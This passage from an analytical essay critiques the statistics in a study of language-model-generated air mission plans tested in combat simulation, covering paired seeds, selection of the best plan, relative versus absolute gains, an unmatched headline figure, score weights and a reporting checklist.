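That is half the earlier margin for the same number of runs. A fall of four points would still not be convincing, but a fall of 9 or 10 points with a similar margin would be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made comparisons of language models several times more powerful.

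The gain depends on the two runs staying matched. If the predicting enemy fires one extra shot early on, it uses up a random number meant for a later shot, and every draw after that can shift by one place. Good practice is to give each unit or type of event its own stream of random numbers, so that an extra shot by one battery doesn't change the numbers another battery draws.

The IFPV appendix lists seeds 1 to 100, so Huang and colleagues may already have matched results. If they published the result for each seed, readers could calculate the paired margin.

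### The best of ten plans

Suppose ten plans each have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester runs each one 15 times. On average, the top scorer will succeed in about 70% of its runs by luck, although it is no better than the others. With 100 such plans, the top scorer will average about 81%. More runs reduce the effect. With ten plans and 100 runs each, the top scorer will average about 58%.

Picking the highest-scoring plan inflates its success rate even when the simulator is flawless. Rerunning that plan with new seeds and reporting only the new result corrects this. For these plans, the new result would average 50%. The 97% from the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment was the best score among six tools, so it needs to be retested in the same way.

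IFPV's test of seven plans has a milder form of this problem. Its best evidence for the predicting enemy is plan 3, whose success rate fell from 84% against Red without a world model to 53.3% against Red with the full world model. The counts are apparently 42 of 50 and 8 of 15, which makes the fall 31 points, give or take 27. Even that margin understates the uncertainty, because someone looking for a striking example would pick plan 3 for having the largest fall of the seven. A few hundred new runs of plan 3 against both enemies would show whether the weakness is real.

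The ranking of the seven plans against the predicting enemy could be due entirely to chance. If every plan had a true success rate of 60%, the rates measured over 15 runs each would typically have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The published rates have a standard deviation of only about 8. Plan 7 came first with 11 successes in 15 runs, and plans 1 to 3 came last with 8 each, a difference of 20 points, give or take 34.

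The averages over all seven plans are more reliable. Success fell 11.1 points, give or take 10.5, from 71.1% without a world model to 60.0% with the full one. The difference between ordinary training and training with extra weight on bombers is less certain, at 10 points, give or take 14. The extra weight may have made Red a better opponent, but this test can't establish that.

Small samples could also explain why the case study reports plan 7 as a failure, if it is the same plan, which the paper does not state. A plan that succeeded in 11 of 15 runs still failed in four, and an accurate description of one of those four could mislead readers about how often the plan succeeds.

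### Two headline percentages

IFPV's 19.4% improvement in mission success is a relative gain. Success rose from 72% to 86%, which is 14 percentage points, and 14/72 is 19.4%. Failures fell from 28% to 14%, so the same result is also a 50% reduction in failures. All three figures are correct, but a commander would probably find it plainest and most useful to hear that the gain was 14 more successes in every 100 attempts against a scripted enemy.

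Relative gains are most misleading when the starting rate is low. If a plan's success rate rises from 1% to 2%, it has doubled, but the plan will still fail 98% of the time.

With 100 runs of each version, the gain is 14 points, give or take 11, so the improvement against that enemy is probably real. The results for individual agents are less certain. Removing the Analyst, which estimates each route's prospects, lowered the success rate by 9 points, give or take 11. The version without the Pathfinder scored 7 points below a language model working alone, give or take 13, which doesn't prove that dividing up the work did any harm.

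The other headline figure, a 31.8% rise in the average suppression rate (the share of runs in which Blue fails), has a bigger problem because it doesn't match the published rates. The average of the eight published suppression rates is 66.2% for No_Brain and 71.5% for the predicting enemy, a rise of 5.3 percentage points, or 8.1% in relative terms. A relative rise of 31.8% would have taken the average to 87.2%.

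Other obvious calculations do not give 31.8% either. The relative rise is 21% with only the plans by Gemini and DeepSeek, and 39% in the test of seven plans when compared with Red without a world model. The appendix also defines the suppression rate as hits divided by shots fired, which conflicts with the definition in the main text. Measured by hits per shot, the predicting enemy would be slightly less severe than the script, at about 16% compared with about 17%.

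The figure may come from runs that are not in the printed table, or from an earlier draft of the table. The code, which Huang and colleagues say is public, or a later version of the paper may explain it. Until an explanation is found, readers can check only the 5.3-point figure.

### How the weights choose the winner

When testers combine several results into one score, as IFPV does, the weights can decide which plan wins. The effect is easy to see in a simpler score that uses only two published results for each set of plans:

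score = success rate − w × average number of aircraft lost

In the difficult setting, DeepSeek's plans succeeded more often than Gemini's against both enemies but lost more aircraft. Against No_Brain, DeepSeek's plans succeeded 65.33% of the time and lost 0.55 aircraft, while Gemini's succeeded 54.67% of the time and lost 0.13. Against the predicting enemy, DeepSeek's plans succeeded 53.33% of the time and lost 1.63 aircraft, while Gemini's succeeded 50.67% of the time and lost 0.96. The scores in this table depend on the weights w, which are invented.

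| w | DeepSeek against No_Brain | Gemini against No_Brain | DeepSeek against the predicting enemy | Gemini against the predicting enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .653 | .547 | .533 | .507 |
| 0.1 | .598 | .534 | .370 | .411 |
| 0.5 | .378 | .482 | −.282 | .027 |

By success rate alone, DeepSeek ranks first against both enemies, and the predicting enemy doesn't change the ranking of the language models. If each lost aircraft cancels out a tenth of a successful mission (w = 0.1), the predicting enemy reverses the order of the top two. If each cancels out half a mission (w = 0.5), Gemini ranks first against both enemies.

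The switching points are more informative than any single score. Gemini overtakes DeepSeek when w exceeds about 0.25 against No_Brain and about 0.04 against the predicting enemy. A commander may not be able to put an exact value on an aircraft, but could probably judge whether losing one is worse than giving up 4% of a successful mission. Both switching points are estimates, and the second is especially uncertain because the success rates behind it differ by less than three percentage points.

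### What a report should state

Official guidance on testing language models already covers part of what readers need. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of government bodies, tells evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also points out that the number of test items determines how small a difference a test can detect. Neither guide deals with simulated combat, where the enemy and the simulator add choices of their own. A usable report of a simulated success rate would state:

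- which enemy the plan faced, what that enemy could see, and whether it followed a script, reacted during the run or had read the plan beforehand
- how hard the enemy searched, such as the number of replies it tried or the computing time it had, with results for more than one level of effort
- the number of runs behind each rate, the number of different plans among them, and whether the compared tests used the same seeds
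- an interval for every rate and every difference, of a kind that works for small samples and allows for repeated runs of the same plan
- how many plans and versions of the software the testers tried before choosing the ones they report, and how the winner did on new seeds
- the weights in any combined score, the separate results that went into it, and the weights at which the ranking changes
- results under changed assumptions, for example with hit probabilities a fifth higher and lower, a delayed convoy, or a Red force in a different place

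Most of this takes little work because the testers already have the information. The last item requires extra runs, but it is the only one that tests the inputs. If a plan succeeds in 86% of runs with the standard hit probabilities but 40% when Red's weapons are a fifth more accurate, a staff needs both numbers, because the margin of error on the first doesn't account for errors in the assumed hit probabilities.
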